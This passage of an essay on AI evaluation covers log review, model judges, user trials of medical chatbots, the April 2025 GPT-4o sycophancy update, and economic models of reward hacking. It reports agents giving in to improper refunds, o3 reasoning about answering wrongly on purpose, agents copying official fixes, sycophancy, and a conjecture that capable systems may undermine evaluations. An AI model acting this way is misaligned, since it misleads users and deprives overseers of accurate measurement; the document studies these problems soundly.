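Kirgis and colleagues then asked whether a good score on the sound tasks meant that an agent could do the job. Real customers press for refunds they are not owed, and in 13 of the 25 sound tasks the simulated customer had instructions to do the same. A model judge looked for runs in which the agent gave in. Under the rubric, a run counted only if a clear policy prohibited the request, the customer applied pressure, and the agent broke the policy to satisfy the customer. Runs in which the agent broke the policy by mistake, before any pressure, did not count.

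Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in to improper requests. The benchmark scores both an improper refund and a harmless failure as zero, but an airline would care a great deal about the difference, since customers soon learn which requests work.

The size of the difference is uncertain. A fourfold ratio could come from 2 violations against 8 or from 10 against 40, and the paper does not give the counts in its account of the comparison. It also does not report precision or recall for the persuasion judge. If the judge wrongly flagged violations equally often for both models, the true ratio would be larger than four. If it misclassified one model's polite agreement as giving way, the true ratio could be smaller.

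Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, suggest a way to include severity. Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that does the worst grade of harm in 1% of tasks still scores 0.99, which looks reassuring and may be unacceptable. For that reason they report safety separately and leave it out of their overall reliability average.

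### Why better benchmarks are not enough

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even well-built benchmarks require people to read the logs, because designers cannot foresee every way in which an agent will solve or evade a task. For example, before the release of Terminal-Bench 2.0, people and language models reviewed its tasks, and its developers tested it for exploits. Users still filed more than 50 reports of defects within months.

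In 12 of the 28 repaired tasks, the defect arose after release because something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed. Evaluators can find many such faults without reading logs by regularly checking that a known correct solution still passes. This maintenance can replace part of log analysis, but evaluators still need logs to find unforeseen behaviour, because a known correct solution follows only the approach its author had in mind.

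### When only the outcome matters

Another objection is that it doesn't matter how the agent succeeded. This is sometimes right. For example, if a computer has verified every step of a mathematical proof, the proof is correct regardless of how the agent found it.

Most benchmark results are used to predict how an agent will do on other tasks. An agent that copied 60 working repairs from a project's version history will have nothing to copy when the maintainers give it a new fault. Checking only the outcome can also miss some harms, such as deleted files or improper refunds. Designers should add checks for the harms they can name in advance, but they will often learn which checks to add by reading logs.

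### How far to trust model judges

The most serious objection to log analysis is that evaluators adopt it because benchmark scores are unreliable, but then rely on language models that also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specified behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, so a model that does the task poorly can still judge the log well.

The evidence for using model judges is strongest when the question is narrow. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, a model judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. Judges do much worse when they have to work out what went wrong. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had people check 1,131 errors that model judges reported in customer-service and coding runs. The human reviewers fully agreed with 49% of the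 reports. In another 26%, the judge had found the right step but explained the error badly, and in 25% it should not have flagged the step.

These judges were open models, and they were at a disadvantage because they saw each run only up to the step in question, while the people saw all of it. More reasoning helped considerably, with one judge's share of unwarranted flags falling from 41% at its low reasoning setting to 16% at its high one. Nobody checked runs in which the judges had reported no errors, so the judges' recall is unknown.

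A stronger model is not always a better judge. *iOSWorld* (2026), another phone benchmark, rescored 128 runs with five alternative judges. Larger judges, and judges from the same family as the agent, did not agree more closely with people, and GPT-5.4 rejected far too many successful runs. Evaluators therefore need to validate each judge on the specific task, and again whenever they change the model.

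Human annotators are also an imperfect standard. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of graduate students agreed on whether a run had succeeded 88.4% of the time. A judge that matches one annotator 88% of the time may be about as good as a second annotator.

Checking against people keeps the problem from recurring at every level, and it is practical because they need to review only a sample. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators took about 20 minutes to check the reported errors in a customer-service run. If 13 models each make five attempts at 50 tasks, they produce 3,250 logs. At that rate, checking all of them would take about 1,083 hours, and checking a sample of 200 would take about 67 hours.

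The results also depend on whether people review the judge's findings before anyone acts on them. Buchanan and colleagues used models to audit Terminal-Bench. They eventually repaired 57.1% of the tasks the models flagged, and the models had flagged 71.4% of all the repaired tasks. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because the models helped to choose the repairs. In a cleaner test on 34 tasks from another collection, people reviewed every task and confirmed 12 of the models' 14 flags. They also found faults the models had missed, including a wrong official answer in a biology benchmark, an error that takes subject knowledge to recognise.

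### What written reasoning can show

The reasoning in a log sometimes shows things that the model's actions don't. In one case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's model o3 wrote that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because a high score would bring a penalty. In another, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its final answers looked the same as those of a model that had never considered doing so.

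The text that a model writes before acting may not reflect the process that produced the action. Dubois and colleagues cite research on this, including a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues on "unfaithful explanations". A written plan to cheat is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that an agent did not cheat. The agent's commands and their results are stronger evidence. If the coding agent writes that it will work out the repair itself and then opens the official repair in the version history, the maintainers should rely on the command. If the actions don't show whether the agent cheated, the maintainers can remove the official repair from the history and run the agent again.

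## Trials with users, and how to combine reviews with scores

Some parts of a goal can be assessed only when people use the system. A log can show that an airline's agent stated the right policy, but not whether the customer understood it or acted sensibly on it. Evaluators can measure this with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who uses the system. If people chose for themselves, those who used it might be younger or better informed, and so get different results even without it.

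*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists the usual comparisons in medicine: doctors against models, doctors with a model against doctors without one, and models alone against models with doctors. It also describes why it is difficult to choose what to measure. A change in a doctor's diagnosis is fairly easy to trace to the model. The death rate matters more to patients, but it depends on many other things.

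### A trial of medical advice from chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether language models help ordinary people make medical decisions. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each of them up to two of ten invented scenarios in which the participant was the patient. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

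One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3 and a third used Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Each group gave 600 answers. Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Alone: right level of care | Alone: named a relevant condition | In conversation with a participant: named a relevant condition |
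|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of up to about 48%.

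The comparison with the control group shows no benefit, and it should matter most to a health service deciding whether to offer such a chatbot. A small benefit is still possible in answers about the level of care, because the margin of error on a difference between two groups of 600 answers is almost six percentage points.

### Where the right answers were lost

Some of the loss came from what people told the models. In 16 of 30 randomly selected transcripts, the person's first message left out necessary information, and in 7 of those the person supplied more later. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one response recommended lying down in a dark room and the other recommended emergency care.

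People also lost correct answers when they chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. The participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than choosing from the suggestions at random. The scoring gave credit for any match, which favours longer lists and may explain part of the gap between models and people.

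Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to break the drop in accuracy into steps. The models identified conditions with about 95% accuracy when given the full scenario, 83% when given a single message written by a participant, and 64% over a whole conversation. The participants' final answers were right 34% of the time. On this analysis, a benchmark with realistic messages and conversations could reveal 31 percentage points of the gap. The other 30 depend on what people decide, which evaluators can learn only by studying people.

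Raman and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration from one trial, and the sizes of the first two steps depend on which is taken first. The conversations behind the first 31 points also came from the trial, so even a better benchmark would need real users at the start.

Two cheaper substitutes for the trial failed to predict its results. The models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. Sometimes a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their accuracy was unrelated to that of real participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose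 the right level of care in either all ten attempts or none, while real people's answers varied.

The participants were not ill, and real fear or pain might change how people describe symptoms and weigh advice. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones have more medical knowledge, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether that will help the people who use them. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did best of three models on questions about breathing problems, though all three still underestimated the urgency of some cases. That study tested the models' answers without patients, so it cannot show whether newer models help users. This question was still open when OpenAI launched a health service for the public in January 2026, a launch described in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of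 triage recommendations*.

Cost is a weaker reason to skip such trials than it may seem. Paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each came to about £2,900, although the doctors' and researchers' time would add a good deal to that.

### Asking users what they think

Asking people whether a system helped them is cheaper still, but their answers may be a poor measure of how well they did. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), changes in users' impressions of a model were associated with changes in their confidence in their own abilities, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.36 on two questionnaires. The coefficients for measured performance were −0.01 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero.

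Many human-AI studies have few participants or rely only on users' ratings. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers on 39 systems built on language models. Only five had more than 30 participants, and only two studied people using the system in everyday life. Of the 25 papers with quantitative results from realistic use, eight reported only users' ratings.

When user satisfaction is part of the goal, evaluators need to ask the users themselves. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) compared four model judges with real users of a personalised research tool. The judges' predictions of what the users liked were no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

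### Combining a large benchmark with a small review

Evaluators can use a benchmark's results on many outputs to organise an expert review of a few.

Suppose the coding agent produces 1,000 changes, of which 70% pass the unit tests. The maintainers review 100 randomly chosen passes and accept 50, then review 50 randomly chosen failures and accept 2. They weight each acceptance rate by the share of changes it represents:

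acceptable share = 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.362

About 36% of the changes are acceptable, roughly half the pass rate. The weights matter because the maintainers chose how many passes and failures to read. If they had read 75 of each and the acceptance rate within each group had stayed the same, the unweighted acceptance rate would have been 27%.

To find the standard error, let w be the share that pass, a and b the acceptance rates among passes and failures, n₁ and n₂ the numbers reviewed, and N the number of outputs:

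SE² = w²a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − w)²b(1 − b)/n₂ + w(1 − w)(a − b)²/N

SE² = 0.001225 + 0.000069 + 0.000044 ≈ 0.00134

The standard error is therefore about 3.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 43%. This calculation treats the 1,000 changes as a sample of what the agent would do on similar issues. The standard error for the share among those 1,000 changes alone is 3.3 points.

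More than 90% of the uncertainty comes from the first term, the reviews of passing changes. Running the benchmark on a million more issues would only reduce the standard error from 3.7 to 3.6 points, so the maintainers would do better to review more passing changes.

If the maintainers had drawn their sample without using the test results, they would have needed about 173 reviews instead of 150 for the same precision. An indicator that separates good work from bad more sharply saves more reviews. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, took answers that people had already judged, split them into ten bands by automatic score, and sampled the same fraction of each band. On datasets of human preferences, the average squared error was 7% to 62% higher without the bands. For one question-answering system, it was nearly three times as high. Adding the best possible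 linear correction to the banded estimate reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

Reviewing more answers from the bands where the automatic scores seem least certain can help, but it can also greatly increase the error. For one system, the scores in the top band were close to perfect, so this rule cut that band's reviews from 25 to 5. But people had judged 23% of the answers in that band to be unsupported by their evidence, and the squared error rose by 72%. Maintainers who assume that passing changes hardly need review would make the same mistake.

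The standard error also leaves out mistakes by the reviewers. If they reject good work, as METR's maintainers seem to have done with some human-written changes, the 36% estimate is too low no matter how many changes they read.

### Random cases and suspicious cases

The estimate of 36% depends on random selection, and any claim about how often an agent does something harmful, such as deleting a branch of the project's code, depends on it too.

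If a failure occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that n random runs do not include it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2% and reviewers read 100 runs, this is 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%, so they have an 87% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If the failure occurs in one run in a thousand, that chance is only about 10%.

When reviewers find no failures, they can calculate how common the failure might still be. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

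(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

One hundred clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. No maintainer would accept an agent that deleted a branch in 3% of runs. Maintainers would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one in a thousand.

These figures assume that the runs are independent and that reviewers notice every failure. The maintainers learn less from ten attempts at each of ten issues than from one attempt at each of 100 issues, because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes. If reviewers notice only 80% of failures, their chance of catching the 2% failure in 100 runs drops from 87% to 80%, and the upper bound after a clean sample rises to almost 4%.

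Reviewers can find rare failures faster by choosing runs that look suspicious, such as passes that took very few steps. Suppose they read 50 of these among the agent's 1,000 runs and find 20 in which it copied the official repair. This shows that the agent cheated in at least 2% of the 1,000 runs. The 40% rate among the runs they read is not an estimate of the overall rate, because they picked runs that were likely to contain cheating. To estimate the overall rate, they need a separate random sample.

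### How US child welfare reviews use both kinds of evidence

The United States government has paired indicators with case reviews for about two decades in its Child and Family Services Reviews. Congressional Research Service (2006) describes this program as the central federal check on whether states comply with child welfare policy.

The Children's Bureau, the federal agency in charge, gives each state a profile of its data. The state adds evidence and assesses its own performance. A joint federal and state team then reviews individual cases, interviewing the people involved, and separately interviews others who know how the system works.

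The indicators make it possible to compare states and follow them over time. NCWCIA's *Child and Family Services Review State Data Profile Quick Reference (Round 4)* (2025), a federal guide, lists seven. According to the Children's Bureau's *CFSR Round 4 Statewide Data Indicators*, they cover safety and permanency (roughly, whether a child has a lasting home), and states receive the results twice a year. The bureau also reports risk-standardised results, which adjust for differences between the children each state serves. An AI benchmark would need a similar adjustment if developers could choose which tasks to attempt.

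The reviews also cover the well-being of children and families, which those indicators leave out. Reviewers need case files and interviews to assess it, much as maintainers have to read code to judge its readability. The official form for the *Statewide Assessment* includes instructions for states to use both quantitative and qualitative evidence, so they cannot rely on good figures alone.

A state that falls short must write an improvement plan that addresses every outcome or system in which it failed. The rule is therefore closer to a set of minimum thresholds than to a weighted average.

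In its summary of public comments, the Children's Bureau reports complaints about the form that reviewers fill in for each case and the online system that holds the results. Some commenters also doubted that the data helped states understand their own systems. The original complaints may have been sharper than the agency's summary of them. Two other features of the reviews would worry an AI evaluator. The Children's Bureau says it has substantially changed the indicators and how it uses them between rounds, which makes long-term comparison harder. It has also let states that meet minimum requirements run their own case reviews, and a state has the same interest in a good result as a developer that tests its own model.

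### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Collecting both kinds of evidence doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. OpenAI faced that problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model it was offering in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

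OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch. Its automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations the company used to approve launches tracked sycophancy.

After talking to the model, some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not mention sycophancy, a risk OpenAI had discussed for some time, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had to choose between these impressions and the favourable figures, and it launched the model because users had responded well. It now describes that decision as "the wrong call".

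The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy to its evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider an early trial phase for volunteers. It made these promises within days of the failure, so they are weak evidence of how well the new process worked.

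Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers. The outcome supports him, but OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt uneasy about half of all updates, blocking all of those would hold back many good updates and prevent few failures. OpenAI would have done better to ask the testers for examples of what bothered them and build a test from those. A few hundred conversations in which users proposed bad plans might have shown the problem before launch.

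### When the evidence conflicts

The A/B test of GPT-4o measured whether users liked the answers, while the testers judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended. People often like flattery, so the test result and the testers' judgment could both be right. When results disagree, evaluators should check whether they concern the same part of the goal. If they don't, a good result on one part doesn't justify dismissing a bad result on another.

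Sometimes results conflict even when they concern the same thing. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues studied two outpatient clinics in Nigeria where health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and were highly satisfied with the advice. Academic doctors who later read some of the notes, without knowing which plans had used the model, preferred the assisted plans. But doctors at the clinics, who assessed and treated the same patients, saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant increase in detection of the conditions tested for.

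The clinic doctors' judgements and the laboratory results should get more weight than the academic reviews in deciding whether care improved, because they were based on the patients. The academic reviewers saw only the notes, and a model can make a plan read better without making it better for the patient. A rule of trusting expert judgement over measurement would therefore have worked for GPT-4o but failed in Nigeria. It is safer to prefer whichever evidence is closer to the outcome that matters.

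Evidence can also seem to conflict when one result is a rate and the other is a single case. If an agent completes 98% of its tasks and a reviewer finds one run in which it deleted a branch, the two findings are compatible. The maintainers should investigate the deletion however high the completion rate is, but they shouldn't conclude from it that the agent is more dangerous than its rival unless they have examined the rival's runs just as closely.

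Another small test can often resolve a conflict more cheaply than a full trial. Raman and colleagues propose that evaluators work in stages. Evaluators first run the benchmark, write down how its conditions differ from real use, and collect a few real interactions to see which differences matter. They then study people's decisions, by trial if necessary, where a wrong assumption would do the most damage.

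If there is no time for another test, the choice depends on which mistake would be worse. Delaying the GPT-4o update by a week would have done OpenAI little harm compared with what followed its release. Evaluators should agree before the results arrive on which findings will stop a launch, because a team with a finished product and a favourable A/B test has a strong incentive to dismiss a tester's doubts as too vague to act on.

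## Why training on an indicator shifts effort away from what it omits

Economists worked out the effects of paying people by an indicator long before developers trained AI systems on one. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over linking teachers' pay to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in order to drill the basic skills in the tests.

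Paying people for one task can make them work harder at it but also draws their attention away from their other tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure those other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be, and that sometimes the best contract has no bonus. For example, few homeowners offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time, though it would be easy to do, because a builder in a hurry would neglect courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to measure. In their model, a fixed fee is best if the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the builder's costs depend only on total time spent, and the builder will do a fair amount of work without a bonus.

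The result depends on whether the tasks compete. If the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best reward for the measured task is

a₁ = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder extra work on one task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder extra work on the unmeasured task becomes as the worker does more of it. Suppose B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1. If work on one task makes extra work on the other harder, with C₁₂ = 0.5, the employer should pay only half of what the measured work is worth. If it makes extra work on the other easier, with C₁₂ = −0.5, the employer should pay one and a half times what the measured work is worth, because the reward also encourages the unmeasured work.

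In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) describes performance measures by their distortion and risk. Distortion is, roughly, how far a measure leads employees away from the mix of work their employer wants, and risk is how much the measure varies for reasons employees can't control. Unit tests have low risk, since the same code normally gets the same result every time, but high distortion if they omit four of the maintainers' five requirements. A maintainer's overall verdict has less distortion and more risk. In an earlier model, Baker (1992) found that imperfect measures lead people to misallocate their effort, which is a reason to tie weaker rewards to them.

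### The effort model applied to AI

In the preprint *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply this reasoning to AI systems. They assume that a goal has at least two parts, that the evaluation measures fewer parts than the goal has, that the system's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited. Effort here means any resource, such as computation, that the system can use on one part of the goal only by leaving less for the others.

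Wang and Huang designed these assumptions so that no alignment researcher would deny them. Their proof also needs two assumptions that are easier to deny. The first is that the quality of each part depends only on the effort spent on it, and the second is that each extra unit of effort brings a smaller gain than the last.

The system need not have aims in any human sense. Its behaviour only has to look as if it maximised a weighted sum of the parts, with these effective weights:

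measured part: λr + (1 − λ)w

omitted part: (1 − λ)w

Here w is the part's value to the people who set the goal, and r is the evaluation's reward for it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the goal itself, drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang would estimate λ by comparing the system's behaviour with and without an evaluation.

The system's effort is in balance when

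effective weight × gain in quality from one more unit of effort

is the same for every part. Otherwise it could raise its weighted total by moving a unit from one part to another. Since an omitted part has the lowest effective weight relative to its worth, it always gets less effort than it would under the true weights, and the quality of the whole falls.

Suppose that passing tests and good documentation are equally valuable, that the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and that the agent has 100 units of effort. One more unit of effort on a part that already has e units adds about 1/(2√e) to its quality. The balance condition therefore makes quality proportional to the effective weight, and effort proportional to the square of that weight. If r and w are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for tests and 0.5 for documentation. The agent then divides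 its effort in the ratio 1 to 0.25, spending 80 units on tests and 20 on documentation.

| Effective weight on documentation | Budget | Effort on tests and documentation | Quality of tests | Quality of documentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 and 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 80 and 20 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 99 and 1 | 9.95 | 1.00 | 10.95 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 200 and 50 | 14.14 | 7.07 | 21.21 |
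| 1 | 250 | 125 and 125 | 11.18 | 11.18 | 22.36 |

When the weight on documentation halves, the benchmark score rises by 26% and documentation gets 37% worse, but the total falls by only 5%. The first shifts of effort away from the best split lower the total only slightly, because the gains on tests nearly make up for the losses in documentation. At a tenth of the original weight, the total is 23% lower.

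An increase in total effort can hide the problem. If a more capable agent has 250 units of effort and the same halved weight on documentation, its documentation quality is 7.07, the same as the old agent's under an even split. A maintainer who compared the two would see no decline. But with the true weights, the new agent would have reached 11.18, so its documentation is 37% worse than it could have been. Comparing each model with its predecessor therefore can't show whether training has neglected an omitted part.

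### How far an omitted part can fall

In these examples the goal still had some influence on the agent's behaviour. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a machine that gives the omitted parts no weight. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Every attribute has a lowest possible value, and limited resources prevent them all from increasing at once. The machine's objective includes only some of these attributes.

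If the machine optimises its objective fully and settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise a measured one, and score higher.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". If the worst documentation an agent can produce is a passable summary of the code, the maintainers may lose little. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can exceed any limit. First, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction must lead to a state that is impossible or unacceptable. (Formally, the feasible states above any given level of value must form a closed and bounded set.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The first condition holds if total value and total resource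 use are each sums over the attributes, the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and the resources needed to increase an attribute further never shrink towards zero.

Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. If each is 5, the total value is 20. If the machine optimises revenue alone and no attribute can go below zero, revenue rises to 10, the other three fall to zero and the total drops to 10.

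In one simulation, the objective contained revenue and engagement quality. Overall value rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. A developer who trains lightly on an indicator and sees real improvement therefore cannot assume that the improvement will continue with heavier training.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

These results are cases of Goodhart's law, which Haupt and colleagues put as "once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law covers several different processes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2018 paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that distinguishes four:

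- Regressional: the version with the highest score usually owes part of it to luck.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds at ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. Longer documentation may be better up to a page and worse at fifty.
- Causal: the indicator and the goal rose together because of something else, such as skill, and the developer raises the indicator without affecting that cause.
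- Adversarial: somebody with a different aim exploits the indicator, as when a developer trains on the test answers to win a contract.

The effort model is closest to the causal variant because an agent can pass more tests without becoming more skilled, by moving effort away from documentation.

Shifting effort is also different from tampering with the measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, whom officials caught in 1989 passing test answers to her pupils to improve her own rating. This went beyond neglecting creative writing, because her pupils' scores no longer measured even their basic skills.

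Wang and Huang make a similar distinction between a "Goodhart regime", in which a system shifts effort under a fixed evaluation, and a "Campbell regime", in which it makes its work harder to evaluate. They conjecture that a system moves from the first to the second once it is capable enough that further honest work brings less reward than weakening the evaluation. Beyond that point, a more capable system might produce worse results. They acknowledge that they have not proved this. The argument assumes that evaluations get no better at covering a system's work as it becomes more capable, and it leaves one step unverified. The conjecture is a weak basis for predicting how current systems will behave, but the distinction is useful because measuring more parts of the goal helps only if the system does not undermine the measurements.

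### Rewarding means as if they were ends

Adding indicators can also cause problems if they reward steps towards the goal. For example, maintainers might credit an agent for diagnosing a fault because diagnosis usually comes before repair. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how poor the results of rewarding such steps can be.

Their example has three states: an ordinary state worth 0 per step, an intermediate state worth −1 per step, and a goal state worth a large amount M. From the ordinary state, the system can try to move to the intermediate state and then to the goal, after which it returns to the ordinary state. Each attempt to leave the ordinary state succeeds only with a small probability ε, so the system can't reach the goal often, but it can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

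Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A system that always moves on earns an average of 0.97 per step, the best possible. Suppose the designer rewards the intermediate state because it leads to the goal, and sets that reward at 5, a twentieth of the goal's value. On the designer's measure, moving on now earns about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5. A system that maximizes this measure therefore stays there, and its true value is −1 per step, the worst possible.

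Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly mixing means and ends leads to this outcome if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. The theorem covers only this example, but they expect the problem wherever systems can reach valuable states only rarely but can linger in less valuable states that lead to them. They cite a game-playing agent that stayed at the top of a ladder instead of finishing the level.

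Developers may make this mistake unintentionally. They often build a reward from people's choices between short pieces of behaviour. People tend to prefer the piece that promises better results later, but common training methods treat that preference as a reward for the behaviour itself. Maintainers who prefer a run with a good diagnosis may therefore reward diagnosis even when no repair follows.

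### Choosing weights when developers respond

If developers respond to a benchmark, its designer can choose the weights with that response in mind. Haupt and colleagues derive the best weights for a laboratory that divides its effort among activities such as buying more computation or collecting training examples. Its scores on the test items are

y = Aa + ε

where a lists the effort on each activity, A describes how much each activity raises each item's score, and ε is random noise. The effort costs ½aᵀCa, so each activity becomes more expensive the more the laboratory does of it. (The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, or swaps a table's rows and columns.) The designer publishes a total score with weights v, and the laboratory chooses its effort to maximise

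vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv

The first term is the expected score and the second is the cost. The third is a penalty for risk, where r is how much the laboratory dislikes risk and Σ describes how much the items' scores vary by chance, separately and together. (This r has nothing to do with Wang and Huang's reward.) Setting the derivative with respect to effort to zero gives

a = C⁻¹Aᵀv

The expected item scores are therefore Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ describes how strongly scores respond to the weights. Its entries are large for items that take little effort to improve.

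The designer values the item scores according to society's weights w and subtracts the laboratory's costs and risk:

wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives (M + rΣ)v = Mw, so the best weights are

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

With a single item, the best weight is w × M/(M + rΣ). If M is 4, the item's weight should be 80% of its social value when rΣ is 1, and 50% when rΣ is 4. An item should get more weight if society values it, if laboratories can improve it easily, and if its score varies little by chance. When the laboratory doesn't mind risk (r = 0), the best weights are w, so ease of improvement affects the weights only in combination with noise. Holmstrom and Milgrom had reached the same formula for workers' pay, in the case where each item measures one activity.

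Competition can reverse the effect of noise on how much weight an item should get. Haupt and colleagues also analyse two laboratories that compete for a prize. The rule has the same form in this case, but the number that replaces r can be negative if the prize is large. Noisy items may then deserve more weight, because they reduce excessive competition.

They audited the items in OLMES, a common collection of multiple-choice benchmarks, using rough substitutes for value, cost and noise, but did not calculate v* for a real benchmark. They took value from the survey of what work people would like AI to do. When they weighted the matches between items and kinds of work by closeness, only 6% were to activities where workers welcomed both automation and assistance, while 27–29% were to activities where workers wanted little or no AI. In a sample of 317 items, each of the 52 mathematics items ranked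 below at least one general-knowledge item on workers' wishes.

The cheapest way to improve an item was fine-tuning the model on worked examples for 50.3% of items, training it by reward for 35.4%, and more pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) for 14.3%. Items in the pretraining group typically cost 29 times as much to improve as those suited to fine-tuning, so equal weights would steer a laboratory towards whatever fine-tuning improves. After allowing for difficulty, items from HellaSwag, a test of completing passages sensibly, were about three times as noisy as items from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, which would be a reason to give HellaSwag items less weight.

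The cost figures come from small models with 4 billion parameters, and the noise figures from even smaller ones with 410 million, so they may not hold for leading systems. They are more useful as an example of an audit than as a guide to which weights to use.

If no item measures part of the goal, no choice of weights can make up for it. Suppose a laboratory can work on coding or on documentation, and every item is a unit test. The documentation column of A contains only zeros, so Aᵀv has a zero for documentation whatever v is. If work on one activity doesn't make the other easier or harder, the laboratory puts no effort into documentation. This omission doesn't show up in the formula, because w lists only the value of the items, and documentation isn't one of them. The designer has to add an item whose score depends on documentation, or hope that work on coding also makes documentation easier.

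### Is the distortion inevitable?

Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Their proof that an omitted part receives too little effort is sound given their assumptions, but it doesn't establish how large the shortfall is. If λ is 0.1 in the square-root example, the effective weight on documentation is 0.9, and the agent still spends about 45% of its effort on it. The total falls from 14.14 to 14.12, a difference too small for a maintainer to notice.

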